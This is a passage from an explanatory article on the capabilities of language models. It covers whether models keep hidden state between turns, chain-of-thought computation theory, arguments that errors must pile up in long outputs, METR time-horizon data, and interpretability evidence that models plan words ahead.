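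If a model picks a number from 1 to 10 before the question and answers honestly, its ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1, whichever numbers it picks most often. A model that picks 7 in 60% of conversations and 3 in the other 40% will say "yes" to 7 at a rate of 0.6 and to 3 at a rate of 0.4. Eleven of the 17 models had totals below 0.05, because they almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about. Any single guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the most likely answer in each separate conversation.

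A few totals came close to 1, including 0.98 for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 1.085 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model that is holding a number should have a total of 1, but a total of 1 doesn't prove that it is holding one. When Huang and colleagues changed the range, GPT-4o's total rose to 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and fell to 0.08 for numbers up to 20, so its total near 1 for numbers up to 10 looks like a coincidence.

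A stateless model could still pass this test if the instruction always led it to the same number, say 7, because later steps could recover that number from the text and answer consistently. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this at a temperature of 0.1, answering yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations and to 6 in 8.5%. But every copy of a stateless model given the same text would arrive at the same secret number, so the number could not vary between conversations with identical text.

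Their second experiment is less convincing. Two versions of GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself after 41 questions on average and never finished, while GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average and finished without contradiction in 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the models having no object in mind. Yet when they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and other properties, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the failures would therefore probably have happened even if the model had remembered its object perfectly.

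### Hidden reasoning

Shanahan and colleagues say in a footnote that the problem is easy to fix by letting the chatbot record its object in an internal monologue that the user can't see. A reasoning model's chain of thought can serve as this monologue. Although hidden from the user, it is ordinary text in the model's context, and it helps only while the program keeps it there.

According to Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning between turns. In the game of Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses its letters. A model acting as host may choose "jazz" in its reasoning, but by the next turn the word is gone. Baldelli and colleagues prove that no agent which sees only the public conversation can play properly. Suppose that "jazz" and "fuzz" both fit the conversation so far, and the player guesses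 "a". The answer must be yes for one word and no for the other, but the agent has the same text in both cases and so the same probabilities. (A host that always chose "jazz" would escape the proof, but would be a poor opponent.)

They then tested four openly available reasoning models, with 50 games for each model and method. After four turns, they copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked whether it was one of five candidates that all fitted the clues. A model passed if it said yes to its own word and no to the other four. The models passed in 2% to 12% of games when the program discarded their reasoning, and in 82% to 98% when the program kept it. Four commercial and academic memory systems, which search notes on the conversation, did no better than having no memory (0% to 14%), presumably because the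 word never appeared in the conversation. Having the model rewrite a short private note at each turn worked about as well as keeping all the reasoning, and the note usually took fewer than 100 tokens.

A model that reasons can also pass a test of this kind without having remembered anything. Huang and colleagues used a magic trick in which the model thinks of four numbers, then follows instructions to duplicate the list, move numbers around, set one aside and discard others. The last number left always equals the one set aside. Without written reasoning, models reported two matching numbers in 0% to 26% of trials, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in every trial. But R1 could choose its four numbers when the final question arrived and work through the whole trick then. To tell whether a model chose a number earlier, a tester has to know what reasoning text was in the context at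 each turn.

### How writing adds steps of computation

Writing down an intermediate result preserves it and also lets the model do more with it, because layers run in order and each needs the output of the one before. Gemma 3 4B has 34 layers, so one forward pass allows about 34 steps that depend on each other. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work on at the same time, but it doesn't increase the number of dependent steps.

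The cache doesn't remove this limit. The output of layer 10 at one position can reach layer 11 and above at later positions through the cache, but never layer 10 or below. Only the written token returns from the top of the model to the first layer, on the next pass. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore perform on the order of T × L dependent steps. For Gemma, 500 tokens would allow about 17,000 steps.

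To use a result from a late layer in an early layer, the model has to express it in words, numbers or other tokens. This may take many tokens, because a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits of information, while the vector that Gemma computes at each position takes up about 41,000 bits. Researchers are studying models that loop through their layers several times before writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes this as a way to add steps without going through language.

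A task can need fewer dependent steps than it seems to. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of 1,000 instructions for rearranging them. Following the list in order takes 1,000 steps. But we could combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, all at the same time, which leaves 500. About ten rounds of this give the final order. In principle, a model with enough layers could do that in one forward pass, though it would still fail on a long enough list. With a chain of thought, it can write down the order of the cups after each instruction, so each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction.

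### What transformers can compute with and without a chain of thought

Complexity theorists have formalized this reasoning in theorems about how a transformer's abilities change with the number of tokens it writes before answering. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives results for inputs of n tokens, where n can grow without limit.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems that transformers can solve |
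|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰ (from earlier work) |
| About log n | Only problems that a computer can solve with working memory of about log n |
| About n | Everything that a finite-state machine can solve, and some problems beyond that |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length n, if the number of components grows no faster than a power of n and a component can check whether most of its inputs are on. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of possible states and changes state as it reads each symbol. The five cups are an example, and their 120 possible orders are the states. Most theorists believe that the cup problem is outside TC⁰ for lists of unlimited length, but nobody has proved it, so the advantage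 of writing roughly n tokens depends on that conjecture.

Merrill and Sabharwal show what a chain of thought makes possible by constructing a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes corresponds to one step of the machine, and attention looks up what the machine last wrote at the current place on the tape. The construction needs numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. It also needs three changes to the architecture: attention that weights its chosen positions exactly equally, attention that leaves out the current position, and a slightly more flexible version of the usual step that rescales vectors. The limits in the first two rows hold with or without these changes.

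*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from different assumptions. It keeps numerical precision constant and lets vector length grow with the logarithm of the text length. Under these assumptions, a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T components can. The circuit can differ for each input length, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that one model works for all lengths. Later work hasn't changed this overall picture. The overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰, and that transformers with a chain of thought of unlimited length can simulate any Turing machine.

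These theorems are about transformers that someone could build, while *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) is about an existing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers modified the generation loop so that the context window moves along a long text while the program adds new tokens at the end. The text can then grow without limit, even though the model processes only a small part of it at a time. This loop can act as a Lag system, an old and very simple model of computation that reads symbols at the front of a queue and adds symbols at the back. Schuurmans and colleagues show that a Lag system with 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. They conclude that Gemini, with a suitable prompt, greedy decoding and unchanged weights, is a general-purpose computer.

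### Why "can compute anything" says little about a particular model

In the Gemini result, the researchers supplied the program as 2,027 rules, and the growing text served as the memory. This shows that the generation loop doesn't prevent universal computation, but not that Gemini would find the right procedure for a problem someone typed in. Similarly, knowing that a laptop is a general-purpose computer doesn't tell us whether it has a program for filling in tax returns.

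Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Malach's theorem, described earlier, does cover training, but only on text that spells out the right intermediate steps. Even with suitable weights, Merrill and Sabharwal think a polynomial number of passes through a large transformer would likely be impractical, and a real context window would run out.

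Huang and colleagues' magic trick shows the difference between being able to write intermediate steps and using them well. The trick applies about ten simple instructions to a list of at most eight numbers, so any of the models could have solved it by writing out the list after each instruction. When ordinary models were asked to reason step by step, their reported scores ranged from 3% to 33%. Among reasoning models, o4-mini scored 36%, o3-mini 97% and DeepSeek-R1 100%. The theorems don't explain why some models used intermediate steps so much better than others.

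The negative results apply more widely because they hold for any weights. No amount of training would let a fixed transformer solve a problem outside TC⁰ for inputs of every length in a single pass. But these results concern inputs that grow without limit. A fixed model may still handle every list of 30 rearrangements that a user will ever type, and we can only find out whether it does by testing it.

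## How to judge the claim that errors must pile up

Writing out intermediate steps lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve in one pass, but every extra token is another chance to make an error. At a New York University debate in March 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented a well-known argument that this makes long answers hopeless. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

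### LeCun's formula

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a later lecture at Harvard, defines e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer 0.004% of the time. Lowering e only delays the decline. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) calculates that the chance of success halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and about every 700 tokens at 0.1%. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he was still calling these models doomed in September 2025.

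In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Fridman asked whether answers might drift back toward the truth, since it is presumably well represented in the training text. LeCun said no. He argued that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions most people ask, but that these are a tiny part of all possible prompts. His example was an English question that a model answers well until someone translates a few of the words into another language. This is a reason to doubt that e will ever reach zero for every prompt. But it has little to do with the length of the answer, because an odd prompt can make a model go wrong in its first sentence.

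### What the formula takes for granted

Miranda lists three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and no error can be repaired. The formula also treats every token as equally able to ruin the answer. We can drop these assumptions one at a time and see what happens to the result.

To drop the constant rate, let eₜ be the chance that token t puts a correct answer out of reach, given that one was still within reach before it. The chance of a correct answer is then exactly

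P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

and this holds whether or not errors are independent. The product shrinks towards zero if the rates stay above some fixed level, but it needn't if they fall quickly enough. Suppose the rate starts at 0.2% and halves every 100 tokens, because the early part of the text settles most of the difficult questions. Success then levels off at 75%. With a constant rate of 0.2%, it would be down to 13.5% after 1,000 tokens and close to zero after 5,000.

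Independence matters when someone estimates e by counting mistakes. If a model averages 10 mistakes per 1,000 tokens and the mistakes are independent, almost no 1,000-token text is free of them. If instead one text in ten contains 100 mistakes and the others contain none, the average is the same, but 90% of the texts have no mistakes.

A few tokens in a text also matter much more than the rest. A wrong digit in the result of a calculation ruins the answer, while writing "big" instead of "large" does no harm. If an answer is correct whenever its 10 decisive tokens are, and each of those is independently wrong 2% of the time, the answer is correct about 82% of the time, however long it is.

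The remaining assumption is that errors are permanent, but a model can correct itself later in the text. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on course and off course. If a text goes off course with probability 0.01 at each step and returns with probability 0.2, it spends 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2) of its time off course, or about 5%, however long it gets. The chance of writing 100 tokens with no error is still 37%, but many tasks allow errors that are later corrected. A program that passes its tests is just as good if the model fixed bugs while writing it. Some errors can't be undone, though, such as an agent emailing the wrong client.

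The table gives the chance of success in these cases. Where repair is possible, success means being on course at the end.

| | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's formula with e = 1% | 37% | 0.004% | about 0 |
| Rate starts at 0.2% and halves every 100 tokens | 87% | 75% | 75% |
| Ten decisive tokens fail at 2%, the others never | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Ten decisive tokens fail at 2%, the others at 0.01% | 81% | 74% | 30% |
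| Errors at 1%, repaired at a rate of 20% per token | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| The same, but one error in 20 is permanent | 91% | 59% | 0.8% |

In the fourth and sixth rows, a small constant rate of fatal errors is enough to bring the decay back. LeCun's critics therefore need to show that this rate falls as the text grows, or is too low to matter at the lengths people use. Showing that models sometimes correct themselves isn't enough. Miranda proposes testing this by having a model write proofs that a program can check, then comparing how well LeCun's formula and the two-state model fit the success rates at different lengths. The post reports no results.

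### A proposal with two error rates

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, develop the idea of decisive tokens into a formula. They divide the n tokens of a text into k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and n − k others:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They expect e_non to approach zero as context accumulates, so the outcome depends on k. If k stops growing at some maximum, the probability of success stops falling as the text gets longer. If k grows as the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens, and with a 2% error rate on each, the chance that all of them are correct is 13%. If k grows only as the logarithm of n, the probability of success falls as a power of n, which is slower than in the square-root case.

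The formula is reasonable, but the evidence that k grows slowly is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. If that share is the same at every length, k grows in proportion to n and the decay is still exponential, though about 11 times slower. They also cite a method that discards 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy, which they take as a sign that k has a ceiling. That result concerns how much of its input a model needs for certain tasks, not how many decisions it has to get right in a long output.

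They also note that sampling several answers and taking the most common one raises accuracy, by 17.9 percentage points on the GSM8K mathematics problems in one study. They believe this could not happen if errors compounded uniformly. But independent errors would produce many different wrong answers, so the correct answer could still be the most common even if most of the samples were wrong.

Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They have therefore shown that slower decay is possible, but we don't yet know whether any model's errors follow their formula.

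### Training on true text, writing from one's own

LeCun's formula could also be too optimistic. It assumes that a mistake leaves the error rate unchanged, but a mistake might well make the next one more likely. With teacher forcing, a model learns only to continue text from its training data, but in use it has to continue its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The model may not know how to recover from a mistake, just as a learner who has only watched recordings of perfect driving may not know how to steer back onto the road.

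Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used a result from imitation learning, the study of machines that learn by copying an expert's decisions. Let ε be the model's average error per token when it continues true text. When the model generates T tokens itself, its total error lies between Tε, if errors don't cause further errors, and T²ε in the worst case.

They measured where the smallest version of GPT-2 falls in this range. The model received 20,000 openings of 50 tokens each from Wikipedia articles and continued them, up to a total of 512 tokens. As a stand-in for the true distribution of text, the researchers used another copy of GPT-2 that had received further training on the same articles. The total error grew faster than the length of the text. Compared with the minimum of Tε, it was 39% higher with plain sampling, 61% higher with greedy decoding and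 70% higher with beam search. (A caption in the same paper puts the figure for greedy decoding above 70%.)

Arora and colleagues describe the growth in errors as near-quadratic, but at 500 tokens the total was far below the worst case of T²ε, which would be about 50,000% above the minimum. At that length, each original error led to well under one further error on average. The excess over the minimum grew roughly in proportion to length, so it might reach 600% at 5,000 tokens if the trend continued, though they didn't test texts that long.

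This evidence is dated, since GPT-2 was a small base model and today's assistants have gone through post-training. For any model, the measure also shows only how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the stand-in, and a text can differ from Wikipedia's without containing anything false. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly objects that text unlike the training data may still be coherent and true.

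### When a model reads its own mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on a task where every mistake is easy to detect. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so failures had to come from carrying out the steps.

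The models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters and answered without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have had about a 50% chance of completing 69 turns without one.

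Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on, so the error rate wasn't constant. The models might perform worse with long contexts of any kind, or their own earlier mistakes might be causing new ones. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with fabricated ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100.

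Both explanations were right. With a fabricated history that contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which must be an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text plausibly tends to follow a record full of wrong totals with another wrong total. In-context learning is similar, except that the examples are correct and imitating them is useful.

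Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the history was correct, but got worse as the history filled with mistakes. Asking models to check their own answers didn't completely solve the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the context helped.

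Reasoning removed the effect in the models Sinha and colleagues tested. With their reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving the task, may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in the preceding text. The other is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. In the reasoning they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

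The first explanation fits the theory of exposure bias, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on text it wrote itself, including its mistakes. Sinha and colleagues note that other researchers proposed this remedy in 2015. We can't tell from their experiment which explanation is correct.

In a further test, they gave the models many words in a single turn and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six words. Among the reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors had been independent and permanent, its error rate per word would have been about 0.01%. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

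Self-conditioning doesn't change the result of LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, because if a single error is fatal, its effect on later tokens doesn't matter. Self-conditioning does matter for tasks where a mistake can be corrected, because it makes recovery less likely. Sinha and colleagues report finding it in more realistic agent tasks as well, including simulated online shopping. They regard it as an observation about current models, not a property of transformers in general.

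Their paper also puts LeCun's formula to a more hopeful use. If each step succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and permanent, the number of steps a model can complete half the time is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lengthens H from 69 steps to 693, so a small gain on a single-step test can mean the model finishes tasks ten times as long.

### A theory in which errors never heal

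Majumdar's *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives exponential decay from more general premises. One part of the theory, which doesn't depend on token-by-token generation, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. If someone asks a chatbot for her sister's birthday without having mentioned it, no model, whatever its design, can reliably answer. Adding the date to the context raises the ceiling. When the task is to write a poem, part of the uncertainty is about taste, and no further information removes it.

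A second part of the theory concerns length. Majumdar measures how far the model's text has moved from a reference answer and counts the text as acceptable while the distance stays within some tolerance. Suppose that at every step, even after a flawless beginning, there is a probability of at least ε that the next token breaks the tolerance. The chance that a text of L tokens is acceptable is then at most

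γ(L) e^(−εL)

where γ(L) is a factor no greater than one that accounts for the extra risk from earlier, smaller errors.

The exponential follows from two premises that this theory shares with LeCun's formula. The first is that ε has a minimum above zero. The second, which Majumdar calls monotonicity, is that adding tokens never brings two texts closer together, so later tokens never undo an error. Whether monotonicity is realistic depends on how we measure distance. It is true by definition if we count wrong tokens, since a wrong token stays in the text, but it is often false if we judge a solution by its conclusion. For example, Gemma 4's arithmetic answer, described earlier, began with −1 and ended with a correction, which a reader would take as the answer.

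Majumdar allows for repair by an outside checker that inspects the text and replaces faulty passages. This repair brings γ(L) closer to one but does not remove the theorem's other factor, e^(−εL). Majumdar expects checkers to work well for code, where syntax and types reveal many errors close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, where the quality of a line may depend on lines not yet written.

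The theory also predicts that errors spread further in poetry than in code, because words that are further apart depend on each other in poetry. This is plausible, but the theorem supports it less than Majumdar suggests. The theorem gives a lower bound on γ(L) for code and an upper bound for poetry, and both bounds shrink exponentially with length. Whether γ(L) shrinks faster for code or for poetry depends on constants that Majumdar doesn't estimate.

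### How long a task models can complete

Language models have kept improving at long tasks. If errors accumulated as quickly as LeCun's examples suggest, that progress should have stalled early. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks, many of them in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on half its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

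A correction in March 2026 lowered these figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so we know only that the Mythos figure is high. The hours are a person's working time, not the model's. The horizon also describes a model together with its tools, not a model writing an answer from beginning to end. A program runs the commands the model writes and adds the results to its context, so error messages and failed tests reveal many of its mistakes.

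Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with a high rate of fatal errors per token. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a 16-hour task. Under LeCun's formula, it would succeed half the time only if its fatal error rate were about 0.0007% per token. Either fatal errors have become extremely rare or models repair most of their errors, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone.

Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% reliability but only 15 minutes for 80%.

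The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, argues that a very simple model fits METR's data. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

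This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, fairly close to the estimated 15. Ord's explanation is that a longer task contains more subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task.

The fit doesn't prove that explanation. METR compares different tasks, and the ones that take people longer may also be harder at each step. The curve can't show where in a task an agent fails, or whether it had already recovered from several mistakes.

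If Ord is right, though, LeCun was roughly right about the shape of the curve, and the dispute is about the failure rate. A 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes implies an 18% chance of failure in each minute of human work, while a horizon of 16 hours implies 0.07%, about 250 times less. LeCun might reply that reinforcement learning and tools amount to the major redesign he called for. But in the interview with Fridman he described a system that works out its answer in an internal representation before putting any of it into words, with a blueprint "extremely different" from that of an autoregressive model. As far as outsiders can tell, the models on METR's chart still write one token after another.

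High reliability is much further off than the headline figures suggest. Under Ord's model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five hours. It would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person 14 minutes or less.

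## How to judge the claim that the model cannot plan

Critics who say that language models cannot plan usually mean that a model chooses each word without regard to what comes later, which it could do and still make very few errors. Because the model commits to one token at a time, they picture it as a poet who looks for a rhyme only on reaching the end of the line. But people also write one word at a time, and the order of the words doesn't show how early the writer thought of them. To judge the claim, we need a definition of planning that an experiment can check.

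### A test for planning

Suppose a model has to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and "an" is right only because of the word after it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use sentences like this one in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, where they define a model as planning if its internal representation of a later word or idea causes it both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). If the model plans in this example, weakening its representation of "accountant" should make "an" less likely.

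The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition matters. A model may already represent Austin when it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But this isn't planning, because the representation doesn't affect the word in between. "Is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was.

Much of the earlier research relied on a weaker test, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a later token from the vectors that the model computes at an earlier position. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the later token. Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, though a probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it,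 researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the text changes. They can add a vector that pushes the model towards a different word (steering) or copy in a vector from a run on another prompt (activation patching).

The definition covers only a modest kind of planning. A model could choose "an" to lead into "accountant" and still be very bad at planning a wedding. The definition also excludes plans that a model writes in a chain of thought, since those are ordinary text in its context.

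*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a more general objection from Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. The fixed number of layers does limit how much planning fits into one forward pass, but some planning, such as finding a rhyme, takes very few steps.

### What teacher forcing rewards

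In pretraining, the penalty at each position depends only on the probability the model assigns to the next token. But penalties at later positions also influence what the model learns to compute at earlier ones, so training can favor computations that help predict tokens further ahead.

Let hᵢ be a vector that the model computes at position i, in any layer below the last, and let ℓⱼ be the penalty for the prediction it makes at position j. Attention at later positions can draw on hᵢ, so the later penalties depend on it too. The training program adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which is the rate at which the total penalty changes as each number in the model changes. For hᵢ, the gradient is

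∂L/∂hᵢ = ∂ℓᵢ/∂hᵢ + ∂ℓᵢ₊₁/∂hᵢ + … + ∂ℓ_N/∂hᵢ

where L is the sum of the penalties. The first term rewards whatever helps predict the next token, and the other terms reward whatever helps with later predictions. If working out a rhyme at the end of one line makes the end of the next line easier to predict, training will favour working it out early.

However, teacher forcing does not reward the model for steering the text toward words that make later ones easier to predict. In the earlier dog example, the next word in the training text is "sat" 60% of the time, "ran" 30% and "slept" 10%. The word after "ran" is nearly always "away", whereas several words can follow "sat". If the model swapped the first two probabilities, giving "ran" 0.6 and "sat" 0.3, its average penalty at that position would rise from 0.90 to 1.11. Its later predictions would be no easier, because training always continues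 with the true text, in which the dog still sat 60% of the time.

Pretraining rewards a model for computing things in advance but not for influencing what comes later. A base model can still learn to write "an" before "accountant", because the people who wrote the training text chose articles to fit their nouns, and a model that anticipates the noun will predict the article better. It can thus learn to imitate the planning of human writers without being rewarded for reaching a goal of its own.

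Reinforcement learning is different because the model's own early tokens become the context for its later ones. An early token that leads to a better ending earns a higher reward, so training makes it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this kind of training may favor planning more strongly, but they didn't test this. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in post-trained models than in their base versions. This fits the suggestion, but the post-trained models also rhymed better in general, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

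### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) examines how much models gain from the later terms of the gradient. It distinguishes two ways a computation at one position can help at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help with the next token. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

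To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models by removing every term of the gradient except the first. This training does not reward pre-caching, though the model can still leave breadcrumbs. If a myopic model predicts about as well as a normal one, pre-caching can't matter much.

The first experiment used an artificial task designed to favour pre-caching. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a model with two layers, but the task is easy if the model has already computed one sine at each earlier position.

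The normally trained models computed the sines in advance, even when the switch was on only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were therefore never needed. Their error ranged from 0.003 to 0.096, depending on how often the switch was on. The myopic models' error ranged from 0.97 to 1.26, where 1.26 is the error of a model that always answers zero.

The difference was much smaller on ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens. The average penalty was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not draw on any earlier token scored 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Preparing for later tokens also barely worsened the normal model's next-token predictions. Another model, trained to predict only the next token while drawing on the normal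 model's stored results, had a penalty of 3.26.

Wu and colleagues then continued training models from the Pythia family, which had already been through normal pretraining. The gap between normal and myopic training widened as models grew from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs and that larger ones do more pre-caching. These results may understate how much today's models pre-cache, because passages of 64 tokens leave little room for long-range preparation and 2.8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

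Planning differs from both pre-caching and breadcrumbs. The models prepared the sines in advance, but a sine doesn't represent a later token, and it didn't affect any output in between. Conversely, a model could plan with breadcrumbs alone. After "Someone who handles financial records is", representing "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an", so even myopic training would reward it.

### Planning a word ahead

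Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary models that break a layer's computation into many features. Most features are inactive on any given text, and an active one often corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as accounting.

All five models did well on sentences that needed "a", the more common article. Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it, and the two smallest always wrote "a". The researchers found features for the upcoming noun that were active before the article. When they switched these features off where a model had succeeded, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five where a model had failed, "an" became much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features didn't help. The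 interventions had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

A sceptic could say that the accounting features are simply associated with the token "an", without any planning in between. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the noun features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker than usual, so a large part of it must normally pass through other features, including some that favour one article over the other. Another objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single long word. Hanna and Ameisen answer this with a second task, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue "is 1". The phrase "is 1" is clearly not a single word, yet the models had features for the coming number here too. Smaller models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

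Maar and colleagues found the same effect in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns with different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". For each pair of nouns, they averaged the model's vectors over the questions that suggested each noun and took the difference between the two averages. Adding this difference at one position at the end of a new question changed the answer and shifted the article before it to match. This happened in every model, which makes planning over one or two tokens the best-supported result in this area.

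### Planning a rhyme

Rhymes can be used to test for planning over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by the company, to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model had improvised, choosing "rabbit" only when it reached the end of the line because the word fitted both the sound and the subject.

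Instead, the researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" there and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became likely to end the line with "green". This intervention had no effect at any other position. The planned word also influenced the words before it. Maar and colleagues recount that suppressing "rabbit" could produce "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer compares the hunger to an animal.

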